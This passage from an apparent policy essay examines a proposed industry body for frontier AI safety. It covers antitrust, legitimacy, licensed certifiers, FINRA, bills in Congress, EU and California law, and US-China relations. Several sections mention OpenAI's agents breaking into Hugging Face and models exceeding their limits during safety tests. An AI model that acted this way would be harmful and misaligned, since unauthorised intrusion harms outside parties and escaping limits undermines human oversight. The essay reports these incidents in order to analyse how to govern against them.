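To adopt binding rules, the companies would need the EU treaty's exception. They would have to prove that the agreement brings real progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts the companies no more than necessary, and leaves enough competition in place. As in America, a common test before release has a better chance than a joint pause, which would struggle to meet the last condition because few strong competitors would remain outside it. Companies can and should ask the Commission for informal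 guidance before they sign.

### How private regimes come to be accepted

People may not respect an agreement even if it is legal. In *Can Non-State Global Governance Be Legitimate?* (2007), Steven Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore use certification programs such as the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to explain how private schemes win acceptance. Environmental groups, timber companies and others founded the FSC in 1993, after governments had failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests. Its inspectors certify well-managed forests, and wood from them carries a label.

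In Bernstein and Cashore's account, companies first join out of self-interest, to get the label or to stop campaigns against them. Home Depot, the American hardware chain, promised in 1999 to favour certified wood after protests at its shops.

The scheme then has to win over companies for which joining is expensive. These companies push for looser standards or set up rival labels. The American timber industry's trade association started one in the 1990s, and a competing scheme founded by European forest owners now covers more forest than the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). The FSC can loosen its rules to keep companies from leaving, but then environmental groups leave.

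A few schemes may get past this. Their members come to see themselves as a self-governing community and obey decisions that hurt them because they accept the body's right to make them. Bernstein and Cashore treat this last stage as a possibility and do not claim that forestry had reached it.

SAFA has not begun the first stage, and the rival label may already exist. If Khanna is right that Zuckerberg drafted the White House pledge, a company that dislikes SAFA's rules can point to a less demanding document with a president's approval. Buyers, who helped the FSC, also have less leverage over AI developers. Roberts and Ziosi note that in some industries a few dominant customers can force suppliers to get certified, but that AI models serve so many sectors that no group of customers has that much power.

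The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called acceptance for a fair procedure input legitimacy, and acceptance for good results output legitimacy. Sports federations rely mostly on output legitimacy. An AI safety body would find that hard, because when no disaster happens, nobody can tell whether the body prevented one or the danger was never there. After a disaster, it would be too late for a fair procedure to save the body's reputation. SAFA therefore needs a fair procedure more than a sports federation does.

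Good procedure isn't enough to get rules adopted either. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought highly of ISO's formal process and wide international membership, yet few companies had adopted its AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi would leave fast-moving technical questions to newer bodies and settled problems to established ones. That seems sensible, but it would give the hardest choices to the bodies with the least experience of hearing from outsiders.

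### What outsiders would be owed

The public has the best claim to be heard, because it would bear the risks without having signed anything. Developers' staff also have a claim, because they are the people most likely to notice a hidden breach, as a Russian anti-doping employee did in sport. They need a way to report breaches to SAFA without losing their jobs, and California's frontier AI law already protects some of them.

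Poorer countries have no frontier developers to represent them, but a pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks would still reach them, and their hospitals would have the least money to cope. Restricting access to models could also hurt them. Under the White House framework, unnamed "trusted partners" get early access to the strongest models, and a country not on that list would have to wait for tools that find vulnerabilities in its software. World trade rules also encourage governments to base their regulations on international standards, so a standard that three Californian companies wrote could become law in countries that were not consulted.

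**Seats for the public.** In the FSC, companies, environmental groups and social groups each hold a third of the votes, and each third is split equally between members from richer and poorer countries. The Bangladesh Accord gave unions half the seats. Both arrangements are much stronger than adding two respected outsiders to a board where company nominees could outvote them. But most FSC-certified forest is in Europe and North America, although the FSC was founded partly out of fear for tropical forests. Votes did not bring poorer countries the money for certification or the customers who would pay for it. Büthe and Mattli's findings suggest that public members also need their own technical staff, or they will learn what matters only after the rules are drafted.

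**Published decisions.** SAFA could publish each ruling with its reasons, so that outsiders could compare how it treated founders and rivals. It could withhold details that would help thieves or people trying to build weapons. Publication would cost little and would expose rules that burden only competitors, so its absence from the White House framework and the Senate bill is hard to excuse.

**A right to complain.** The World Bank has had an Inspection Panel since 1993. Two or more people who think a Bank project harmed them because the Bank ignored its own policies can ask the panel to investigate. The panel reports to the Bank's directors and can't order compensation. A similar right would have let Hugging Face open a case after the break-in without suing. It helps less against dangers that outsiders can't see, so staff and safety groups would need it too.

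**Independent review.** ICANN's outside arbitrators can rule that it broke its own bylaws. Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 with $130 million from the company, makes binding decisions on individual posts and overturned most of the first Meta decisions it reviewed. Its policy advice is not binding, so when Meta rewrote much of its policy on posts in January 2025, the board could only criticize the company afterwards for acting hastily. A reviewer for SAFA would need power over the rules themselves, including the definition of a frontier model.

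Published decisions and a right to complain are the easiest to add, and the founders could promise both before SAFA opens. Seats and reviewers matter more when a rule is expensive, but someone has to choose who fills those roles. If the three companies chose, SAFA would have the same weakness as the sports court in Lausanne, whose arbitrators come from a list that sports bodies ultimately control. Universities, unions and safety groups could nominate some members, but the founders would still have to decide which groups qualify, unless a government decided for them.

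## How much state power would the system need?

A government that only helped choose SAFA's outside members would use very little of its power. It could also make developers join, approve SAFA's rules, or block a dangerous model itself. Diamond dealers needed the state mainly to uphold their arbitration agreements, while American nuclear operators had a regulator that could shut down their plants. Most proposals for AI fall between the two.

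### The shadow of hierarchy

Companies sometimes follow private rules because they fear that the state will otherwise impose worse ones. Political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy, where "hierarchy" means the state's power to give orders. The threat can work without a new law, but only if companies believe that the state could and would pass one.

Suppose a law would cost each of six developers $500 million a year, while a private rule costs each of them $100 million. If the law is 30 percentage points more likely without the private rule, keeping the rule saves each developer an expected $150 million, which is more than the rule costs. But if one developer cheats, the law may become only 5 points more likely. The cheat saves $100 million and adds $25 million to its expected costs. The threat of a law gives the industry a reason to have rules, but somebody still has to catch and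 punish the companies that break them.

*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) studies voluntary environmental agreements in the European paper and plastics industries. Companies became willing to regulate themselves when governments threatened to legislate. Once the agreements had headed off a law, the threat weakened, and companies were under little pressure to keep their promises. One industry performed better than the other, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to different market incentives.

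SAFA could weaken the threat behind it in the same way if its opening persuaded Congress that no law was necessary. The threat was not strong to begin with. The White House had let its own draft order stall before telling the companies to agree on standards. In September 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

Even a credible threat of legislation can backfire. Niclas Meyer's paper for the London School of Economics examined self-regulation among European companies that move freight by a mix of road, rail and water. The companies believed the European Commission's threat to legislate, and public bodies had a good deal of control over the private talks, yet the threat was counterproductive. One possible reason is that a company that expects to do better under a law has an incentive to let private talks fail.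 In AI, the companies that asked for federal oversight are the ones planning SAFA. Meta and Nvidia opposed federal oversight, so they should be the keenest to prevent it with private rules, but they are not among SAFA's planners.

Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, argue that private rule-making can also succeed where governments cannot reliably make or enforce law, because other things, such as pressure from foreign governments, can take the state's place. Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, concludes more cautiously that effective and legitimate rules may still need a well-functioning state somewhere, even if it is abroad. The United States is not a weak state, but it has no general law on frontier AI. California and the European Union, which do have such laws, may have to provide the pressure that the federal government doesn't.

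### Voluntary standards

The proposal in *Taking Standards Seriously* (Alexander Mueller and Yoo, 2025) would need the least state power. Open standards bodies would write AI's rules, and companies would decide whether to adopt them. Mueller and Yoo call this "second-best" because the ideal regulator, which would be expert, fast, cheap and answerable to voters, doesn't exist. They therefore compare voluntary standards with governments as they are.

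Governments have sometimes chosen technical standards badly. In the 1990s American officials promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that let the police listen in. They soon gave up after a researcher published serious flaws in it. When companies are free to choose, a poor standard loses. Many people expected Bluetooth to connect computers to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies also compete with each other. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, grew tired of the slow pace at the internet's main standards body and helped set up another. Governments would also struggle to hire enough experts, since a new PhD in AI can earn as much as $800,000 a year at a company.

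Mueller and Yoo want the state in the background. They cite research by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, who found that American companies cut toxic emissions faster where the threat of regulation was greater. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also punish a company for deceiving the public, so a developer that falsely claimed to follow SAFA's standards could face a federal case. This would give SAFA some legal support from the start, although a company could avoid the risk by promising very little.

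The Wi-Fi example also shows where the argument is weakest. A laptop that ignored the Wi-Fi standard couldn't connect to Wi-Fi networks, so manufacturers complied without any threat of punishment. A model released without a safety test works just as well as one that passed, and it reaches customers sooner. Mueller and Yoo accept that some standards will cost companies money without any immediate benefit, and that companies might prefer the most lenient standards body. They reply that the academics and campaigners left behind could write a stricter standard, and that companies using the weaker one would then face a public backlash. This might work for bias in hiring software, which many outsiders understand, but frontier AI companies hold most of the knowledge needed to write a rival standard for their models.

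### Licensed certifiers and protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would reward developers for accepting private oversight. The reward is protection from tort claims, meaning lawsuits for harm caused by negligence and other civil wrongs. His scheme would work like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
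2. Each private body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer can apply to any of them for a certificate, or stay out.
3. The private body audits the developer once a year.
4. While the certificate lasts, nobody can bring a tort claim against the developer over harm that somebody else caused by misusing its model.
5. The developer loses this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The private body can also withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
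6. The commission regularly re-examines the private bodies, and can cancel the licence of one that ignored breaches or was otherwise negligent.

Ball compares AI developers to phone companies, which the victims of telephone fraud can't sue. He thinks developers are in a similar position because nobody can foresee everything that people will do with a machine that reasons. Without some protection, judges and juries would set the first safety rules case by case, after accidents, and a single bad ruling could set the industry back for months. Developers would accept audits in exchange for more legal certainty.

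Developers might all apply to the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal would discourage this by making a certifier's clients share the consequences of its failures. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lenient certifier, and one of B's models causes a major harm because the certifier checked it badly. The commission can cancel the certifier's licence, and both companies then lose their protection. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. This would deliberately put developers in the position that nuclear utilities were in after Three Mile Island, when one company's accident threatened them all.

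Whether the threat of cancelling a certifier's licence works depends on how likely the commission is to do it. If a lenient certifier saves a company $50 million a year and protection from lawsuits is worth $1 billion a year, choosing the lenient certifier pays unless the yearly chance of cancellation is above 5%. The commission might easily cancel the licence of a certifier with two small clients. If the same certifier covered Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, cancelling its licence would expose all three to lawsuits because of one company's mistake, and officials would hesitate. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument meant for serious misconduct. Developers might reasonably conclude that the certifier with the most large clients was the safest choice, however lenient it was.

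The scheme could also leave some victims without compensation. A person who lost their savings in an AI-assisted fraud could sue only the fraudster, who may be penniless or impossible to find. Ball notes that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, whereas they receive about 85% of the money paid out by a federal fund for vaccine injuries. Certified developers could pay into a similar fund, which would make his bargain fairer. He also suggests legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

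Developers would remain liable for what their models did while the developers themselves were using them, so OpenAI would have had no protection after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But the certificate would cover a developer's whole operation, including models it never releases, so a company that wanted protection against claims over misuse would also have to let auditors check its internal work.

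### Compulsory oversight from private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would not let companies stay out. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of law and economics, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies planning SAFA. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
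2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or charities, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that result.
3. Every company in the field has to hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch later.
4. The private regulator turns the government's goal into detailed requirements. It monitors the company, and can fine it or order changes.
5. The government checks the results. It suspends or cancels the licence of any private regulator that falls short.

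Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) updates the idea for frontier models. A government could require, for instance, that a model not raise the risk of a terrorist group building a biological weapon above the level that existing tools create. Licensed regulators would design the tests. Because these regulators could earn a profit, investors would have a reason to fund better ways of monitoring AI, which public agencies are not good at inventing. The regulators would compete on price and convenience, but the government would set how much danger they could allow.

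They might still compete on leniency. Hadfield and Clark give two examples of private checking that failed. Credit-rating agencies, which no government body formally oversaw, gave high grades to investments that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The US aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the safety checking of its own 737 MAX, then lacked the money to supervise that work properly. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

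Proponents of licensed private regulators argue that a regulator that cheats risks losing its licence and all its clients. The government could close it because other regulators could take over those clients. Rival regulators would also have a motive to report it. The government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

These are good arguments for an industry with 1,000 companies, but there may be only about half a dozen frontier developers. A government that supervised five regulators instead of six developers would save itself little work. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three companies could not support a competitive market in regulators. A regulator whose main client was Google might have to close if Google left, so it would be slow to order Google to delay a model.

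Measuring the results is just as difficult. A government can count car crashes, but the worst AI accidents would be rare. Suppose developers under a strict regulator have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and those under a lenient one a 3% chance. After five years, the chance of a clean record is 95% under the strict regulator and 86% under the lenient one. The government would probably see no disasters under either and could not tell which was better. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

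Hadfield also proposes a public register of frontier models, which could be useful even without a market in regulators. A developer would have to tell the government, in confidence, how it built and tested each model and what dangers it knew of. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, so suspending a model's registration would quickly cut off its sales. The register would provide the gatekeeper that SAFA lacks, without depending on Amazon or Google to punish a company they partly own. Hadfield leaves open whether it should also cover models that a company uses only internally.

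### What FINRA has and SAFA would lack

In July 2026, Hassabis suggested a body modeled on FINRA as an alternative to a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Later that month, three policy researchers wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body, and that its success would depend on the details of its design.

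FINRA oversees some 3,200 firms. When it wants a new rule, it sends a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Hadfield gives the example of Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a system for supervising its own staff. If a firm has no proper system, FINRA brings the case rather than the SEC, which enforces the securities laws themselves.

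FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that trade securities with the public | Voluntary, with the rules undecided |
| Rules | The SEC has to approve them | No government approval |
| Fines | A firm that doesn't pay can lose its right to trade | Possible only if members agree to them by contract |
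| Expulsion | Closes the firm's business with the public | The company could go on training and selling models |
| Appeals | The SEC, then a federal court | No tribunal announced |

SAFA could arrange fines and appeals by contract, but only a legislature could make membership compulsory.

Congress would be unwise to make SAFA membership compulsory without government supervision, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could then shut a competitor out of the industry. Courts might also block it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that the Constitution doesn't let a private body use such power without government supervision. An AI version of FINRA would therefore need a public agency that understood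 the technology well enough to review its decisions.

FINRA's record is also mixed. Bernard Madoff ran a huge fraud for years while his firm belonged to FINRA and its predecessor, and both FINRA and the SEC missed it. Hadfield notes the complaint that FINRA now resembles a government agency so closely that it has lost the advantages of being private. The 1938 law it operates under allowed more than one such association, but brokers now have no alternative.

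### A public regulator that can block models

A public regulator could bind a developer that refused to sign a contract. It could also stop a model before it harmed anyone, and voters could hold politicians responsible for the regulator's mistakes. No private body can do all of this, however good its contracts are.

Ball fears that a central regulator would be too slow and too open to political interference, so he would let his commission license private bodies but not write broad rules itself. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public engineers would have the incentives or support to invent new ways of monitoring AI. Both objections are more persuasive against a regulator that writes detailed technical rules than against one that can simply order a halt, because stopping a company that has skipped a test takes much less expertise than designing the test.

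*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills of this kind that Congress had by 4 December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsor | Who would test models | What else is distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
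| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representative Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest. It would require models to meet government standards before a company used them, even internally. It would make developers liable when their models did something unintended that hurt outsiders, which fits the Hugging Face case closely. It would also let CAISI, the federal testing centre, require companies to keep a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

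The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If the president signed it in April 2027, those measures would start in October 2028, and developers might release several generations of models before then. SAFA could be most useful in that gap, by testing models and training auditors who could later work under the law. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would need such people permanently.

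None of the three is close to becoming law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. But the threat was growing by December. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, although President Trump could still veto their bills. Some Republicans also wanted a power to halt models. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for much AI legislation, supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue".

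In July, supporters of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, however, all three bills left stronger state laws in place.

Companies can also try to weaken the threat by helping to write the law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. A weak federal law could be worse for a private regime than no law, because if Congress believed it had dealt with the problem, companies would have less reason to fear a stronger law.

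### Laws already in force

SAFA wouldn't have to wait for Congress, because two existing laws could give its rules some force.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little for a company as rich as Anthropic.

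But the law does let California punish a company for breaking its own published framework. Each of SAFA's members could write into its framework that it will follow SAFA's standards and obey its orders to halt. Breaking a SAFA rule would then also break California law, without any new legislation. A company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Members could make the promise on the day SAFA opened, and refusing to do so would be strong evidence that a company wasn't serious.

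The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with advice from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners, sets out how to do this. Signatories promise to set limits on the risks they will accept, bring in outside evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

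Although the code is voluntary, Meta must still show the European Commission that it meets the AI Act's duties in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

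Of the arrangements already operating, the EU's AI Act and its code of practice come closest to giving frontier AI a private rulebook backed by state power. Companies helped to shape the code, but the law still applies to any company that leaves it. SAFA could ask the Commission to treat its tests as evidence that a company has met its duties under the Act, which would give developers a reason to join SAFA. The main gap is internal use, because the Act mostly covers models that companies put on the European market.

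### Lawsuits

Courts can act even where legislators have not. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). In an ordinary negligence case, the person suing must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

In a lawsuit, a judge can also order a company to hand over its emails and logs, whereas METR and Redwood Research saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them about the break-in. But a lawsuit can take years, and it usually begins after the harm is done.

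Private standards help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. Mueller and Yoo point out that a company can cite its compliance with a respected standard as evidence in its favour, though not as conclusive proof. A victim could likewise cite SAFA's rules against a developer that ignored them, even one that had never joined, so SAFA would have some influence over companies outside it.

Its members could not protect themselves by writing easy rules, however. In 1928 two American tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court still held the owners of these two liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A judge could likewise hold a developer liable for skipping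 a safety test that SAFA had left out of its rules.

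## Would private rules hold across rival states?

California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, and the European Commission can order a model off the European market. Neither can make DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, postpone a training run. That would normally take a treaty, and the American and Chinese governments have agreed on very little about AI, so a private regime that companies from both countries joined might come sooner.

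### Why companies might agree first

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the text with the Seoul commitments, which mostly Western companies had made seven months earlier. Both sets promise red-teaming, openness about what models can do, and staff responsible for safety, and some of the wording is identical. Over the same period, the US and Chinese governments reached one agreement on advanced AI, that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer suggests that companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments build something permanent.

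Engineers also copy each other without asking permission. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* argues that a safety protocol at one major laboratory can influence developers worldwide faster than a treaty. This is probably true of methods that make a model better or cheaper to run, but less likely for a rule that reduces sales. The same article warns that developers may move to countries with looser rules.

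Technical rules can also survive bad relations between governments. The nuclear operators' association, WANO, kept running after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal made at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, under which the United States and China would keep their own laws but recognise each other's tests and use the same terms for incidents. Its precedent was the 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet warships avoid collisions. That agreement is a limited precedent for private rules, because governments made it and controlled the ships.

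### AI as national power

Medieval rulers sometimes drew merchants into their quarrels, as when French officials seized the Flemings' goods at Lagny. But no king expected the cloth trade to decide who would dominate the world, which is how many officials now talk about AI. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* quotes President Trump's post "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026 he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Two months later the United States and nine allies signed a pact to secure the AI supply chain against China.

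Companies are less separate from the state in China. Graylin reports that the state now owns part of DeepSeek. The industry ministry guides the alliance behind the 2024 commitments, and Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies are therefore unlikely to sign a pledge the ministry opposes, and one it supports may later become law.

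The Chinese or American government could order its companies to leave a joint regime, so a developer's promise would be reliable only as long as its government allowed it to take part. Sports federations have mostly avoided this problem because ministers want their teams to play.

Kristy Loke, who wrote part of the Shanghai account, thinks Beijing does not regard a lead of a few months in frontier models as decisive. That might help, because a joint limit is easier to keep when neither side expects one round of competition to decide the outcome. American developers, however, seem much more inclined to believe that it could.

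### What Chinese developers have signed

Three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul commitments, as have the leading American developers. Zhipu joined at the start, and MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.ai followed in February 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute credited Zhipu with a published safety framework, although METR's count that year left Zhipu out.

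| Document | Chinese signatories | Thresholds for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024–25 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.ai | Each company sets its own |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | None |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | None | None |

The thresholds are the most important difference between the first two documents. The Chinese text says more about securing data and about open-source models, but it doesn't ask companies to name a level of danger at which they would stop. Singer suggests Beijing left this out because it wanted to encourage the industry and may have found such limits too restrictive.

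Chinese scientists have gone further than companies, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes several who have warned of catastrophe. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. MIRI, a Californian institute that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, chose these quotations to show that China is willing to talk, and they provide little evidence of what Chinese laboratories do.

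People who attended the Shanghai conference disagree about how China approaches AI safety. Graylin's contacts said that for Chinese regulators "safety" mainly meant controlling information, and that laboratories treated it as a matter of compliance. Loss of human control was largely absent from their priorities. Paul Triolo saw a big change since 2025, especially at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which now tests models and AI agents throughout their development. Both accounts may be accurate, since Graylin's mainly describes companies and Triolo's mainly describes research institutes. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark aimed at problems such as data leaks and false answers, which is closer to Graylin's account.

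### Could a Chinese developer join SAFA?

Chinese developers would have some reason to join SAFA. Graylin reports that they earn little from text models at home and increasingly depend on foreign customers, and that a respected safety certificate might reassure those customers. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell 2026) notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and that the Trump administration is considering making American companies disclose such use. Chinese models also cause the kind of incident SAFA is meant to handle. The German Marshall Fund lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that exceeded their limits during safety tests in 2026.

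The obstacles to Chinese membership are larger. The United States put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025, eight months after the company signed at Seoul. As a SAFA member, Zhipu would have to show unreleased models to auditors approved by three American competitors. SAFA may also work closely with CAISI, which is part of the department that enforces the chip controls. The reported plans do not mention Chinese members, and full membership for them looks very unlikely for now.

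A looser link is more plausible. SAFA could publish its tests, and a Chinese institute could run them on Chinese models and exchange results. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills, but Triolo points out that it builds its own models, depends on government support and has no evident legal power to demand access to other companies' models. American auditors would have good reason to doubt its independence, and Chinese officials could likewise doubt the independence of a body that Google and OpenAI founded.

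### Chips and export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to Graylin, Chinese developers therefore still do most of their frontier training on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. This gives foreign suppliers leverage over companies such as Moonshot that nobody has over Google, which makes its own chips. In theory, a data centre in Southeast Asia could refuse to rent to a developer that failed a safety audit.

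Using that hold would speed up the search for a replacement. ICANN faced the same danger when Ukraine asked it to delete Russia's domains. Huawei is the most likely replacement. Graylin's contacts put its chips about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and Huawei compensates by joining up to 8,192 of them into a single Atlas 950 SuperPoD system. Triolo expects state-backed cloud companies to be its first users, and expects companies with reliable access to Nvidia's chips to keep using those for their largest training runs. Zhipu has already trained a version of one model on Huawei hardware. A Chinese developer using Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre would be beyond the reach of every American gatekeeper.

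Huawei's hardware is not yet ready to take over. The full Atlas 950 was due only in the last quarter of 2026, and developers must spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips. Projections in the US Congress suggest that China will not match the H200, an older Nvidia chip, until 2028. Graylin concludes that the American controls do hinder Chinese developers, but that tightening them further would achieve less because those developers have learned to adapt.

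Chinese developers told Graylin that the controls make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power cut back on testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is probably true of some laboratories. However, more chips would also let those laboratories build more dangerous models.

China may add controls of its own. Graylin cites July press reports that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after meeting technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most capable ones, including unreleased models. Yet leaders of Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressed them to stop publishing weights. Graylin sees three possible explanations: the government had not yet told the laboratories, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restriction would be narrower than a general ban on open weights.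 If it covered only unreleased models, foreign testers could still download and test the published ones, but an auditor would probably need Beijing's permission to run an unreleased model on computers outside China.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to chips to support a treaty, not a private regime. An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import the best chips. He points out that some steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, fewer than supply any of the controlled nuclear goods. The plan becomes weaker as Huawei's chips improve, and it needs the agreement between governments that private rules are supposed to make unnecessary.

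### Openings between the governments

After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". The preparatory talks did not cover chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November the governments were also planning to exchange good practice in testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

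A private regime could make the warning channel more useful. Officials can pass on only what they know, and companies hold the logs. The two states would also need to agree on what counts as a serious incident and how quickly to report it. SAFA already plans to write reporting rules for its members. If it published them, Chinese institutes could comment on them or adopt the same categories without joining.

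Beijing might prefer a forum of governments. In July, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, one of the founders, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Several of Graylin's contacts volunteered support for an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency. That suggests they might accept common tests, but not ones set by a group of Californian companies.

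### What can be standardised yet

Existing standards bodies already bring the two countries together. Roberts and Ziosi report that 45 countries take part in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, each with one vote. China is very active in it. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) cites the Chinese regulator's count of 29 general standards and 49 for particular uses such as smart cities. It also reports that China has worked with other countries on a proposed guideline for the risks of generative AI. OpenAI is largely absent from such work, according to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees.

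Roberts and Ziosi think standards bodies such as ISO should keep to "trailing-edge" matters, where experts already know what good practice is. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop and needs consensus, so a detailed test for a new model would be out of date on publication. They distinguish a standard, which can describe how a company should manage its risks, from a specification, which sets out exactly what to measure. A shipping container needs only a standard for its size and strength, but an AI model also needs specifications, which newer industry groups and government safety institutes are better placed to write.

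On this view, rival countries could already standardise the terms for describing incidents, risk management and much of the security for model weights, but not yet how to test whether a model would escape human control. This division makes sense within one country or among allies. Between rivals, the newer bodies are a weak point because most are national institutes or American industry groups in which China has no seat.

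Roberts and Ziosi studied bias in language models, where countries disagree about the goal. One interviewee said that following an American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal in Britain. Governments should disagree less about pathogens, since hardly any of them wants a chatbot to help make one. But a good test of whether a chatbot can help contains dangerous knowledge, and neither the United States nor China is likely to share its best test with the other.

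### If only American companies joined

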